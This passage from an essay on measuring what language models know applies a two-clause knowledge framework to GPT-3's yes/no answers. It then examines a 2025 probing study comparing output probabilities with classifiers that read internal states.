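Flint applies the framework to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. The setup is the prompt, and the answer is "yes" if the first word of the response is "yes" and "no" otherwise. These functions are simple and don't conceal a model of the subject like the one in Z. The convention counts "I'm not sure" as a "no", so a model that always gave that response would be counted as correctly rejecting every wrong answer. It would still fail clause (ii), because it would never say "yes" to the right answer.

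Testing clause (i) is much harder. Flint notes that we have to imagine a range of universes, with a separate GPT-3 trained in each on different data. We assume that if the flight from London to Paris took longer, the training data would reflect this and so would the model's answer, but we can't train a model in such a universe to check. In the actual universe we can ask about the true flight time and all the wrong ones, but this is like checking only the top row of Bob's table, where a Bob who looks at the sky and a Bob who is convinced it is always blue give the same answers. Asking about many routes is a reasonable substitute because it shows whether the answers vary with the facts, but it doesn't show what the model would have said about this route if the facts had been different.

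In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measure a model's knowledge by how often it scores a correct answer above an incorrect one. They tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, sampling 1,000 answers to each question from each model. They compared scores based on the models' output probabilities with those of a linear classifier that read the models' internal states, which they had trained on other questions so that it wouldn't learn the answers itself. The classifier's scores showed more knowledge in every case, by 40 per cent on average. For 9 per cent of the questions, it ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts. Gekhman and colleagues note that recognising a wrong answer doesn't guarantee knowing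 the right one, which is partly why they ranked the answers to each question. But an answer can rank first without getting a "yes". When they asked who makes the Volvo B58, a bus, the classifier gave "Volvo Buses" a 46.5 per cent chance of being correct and every other answer less than 10 per cent. This counts as perfect knowledge by their measure, but if a "yes" required a score above 50 per cent, its output would have been "no" for every answer, including the right one, and it would have failed clause (ii).
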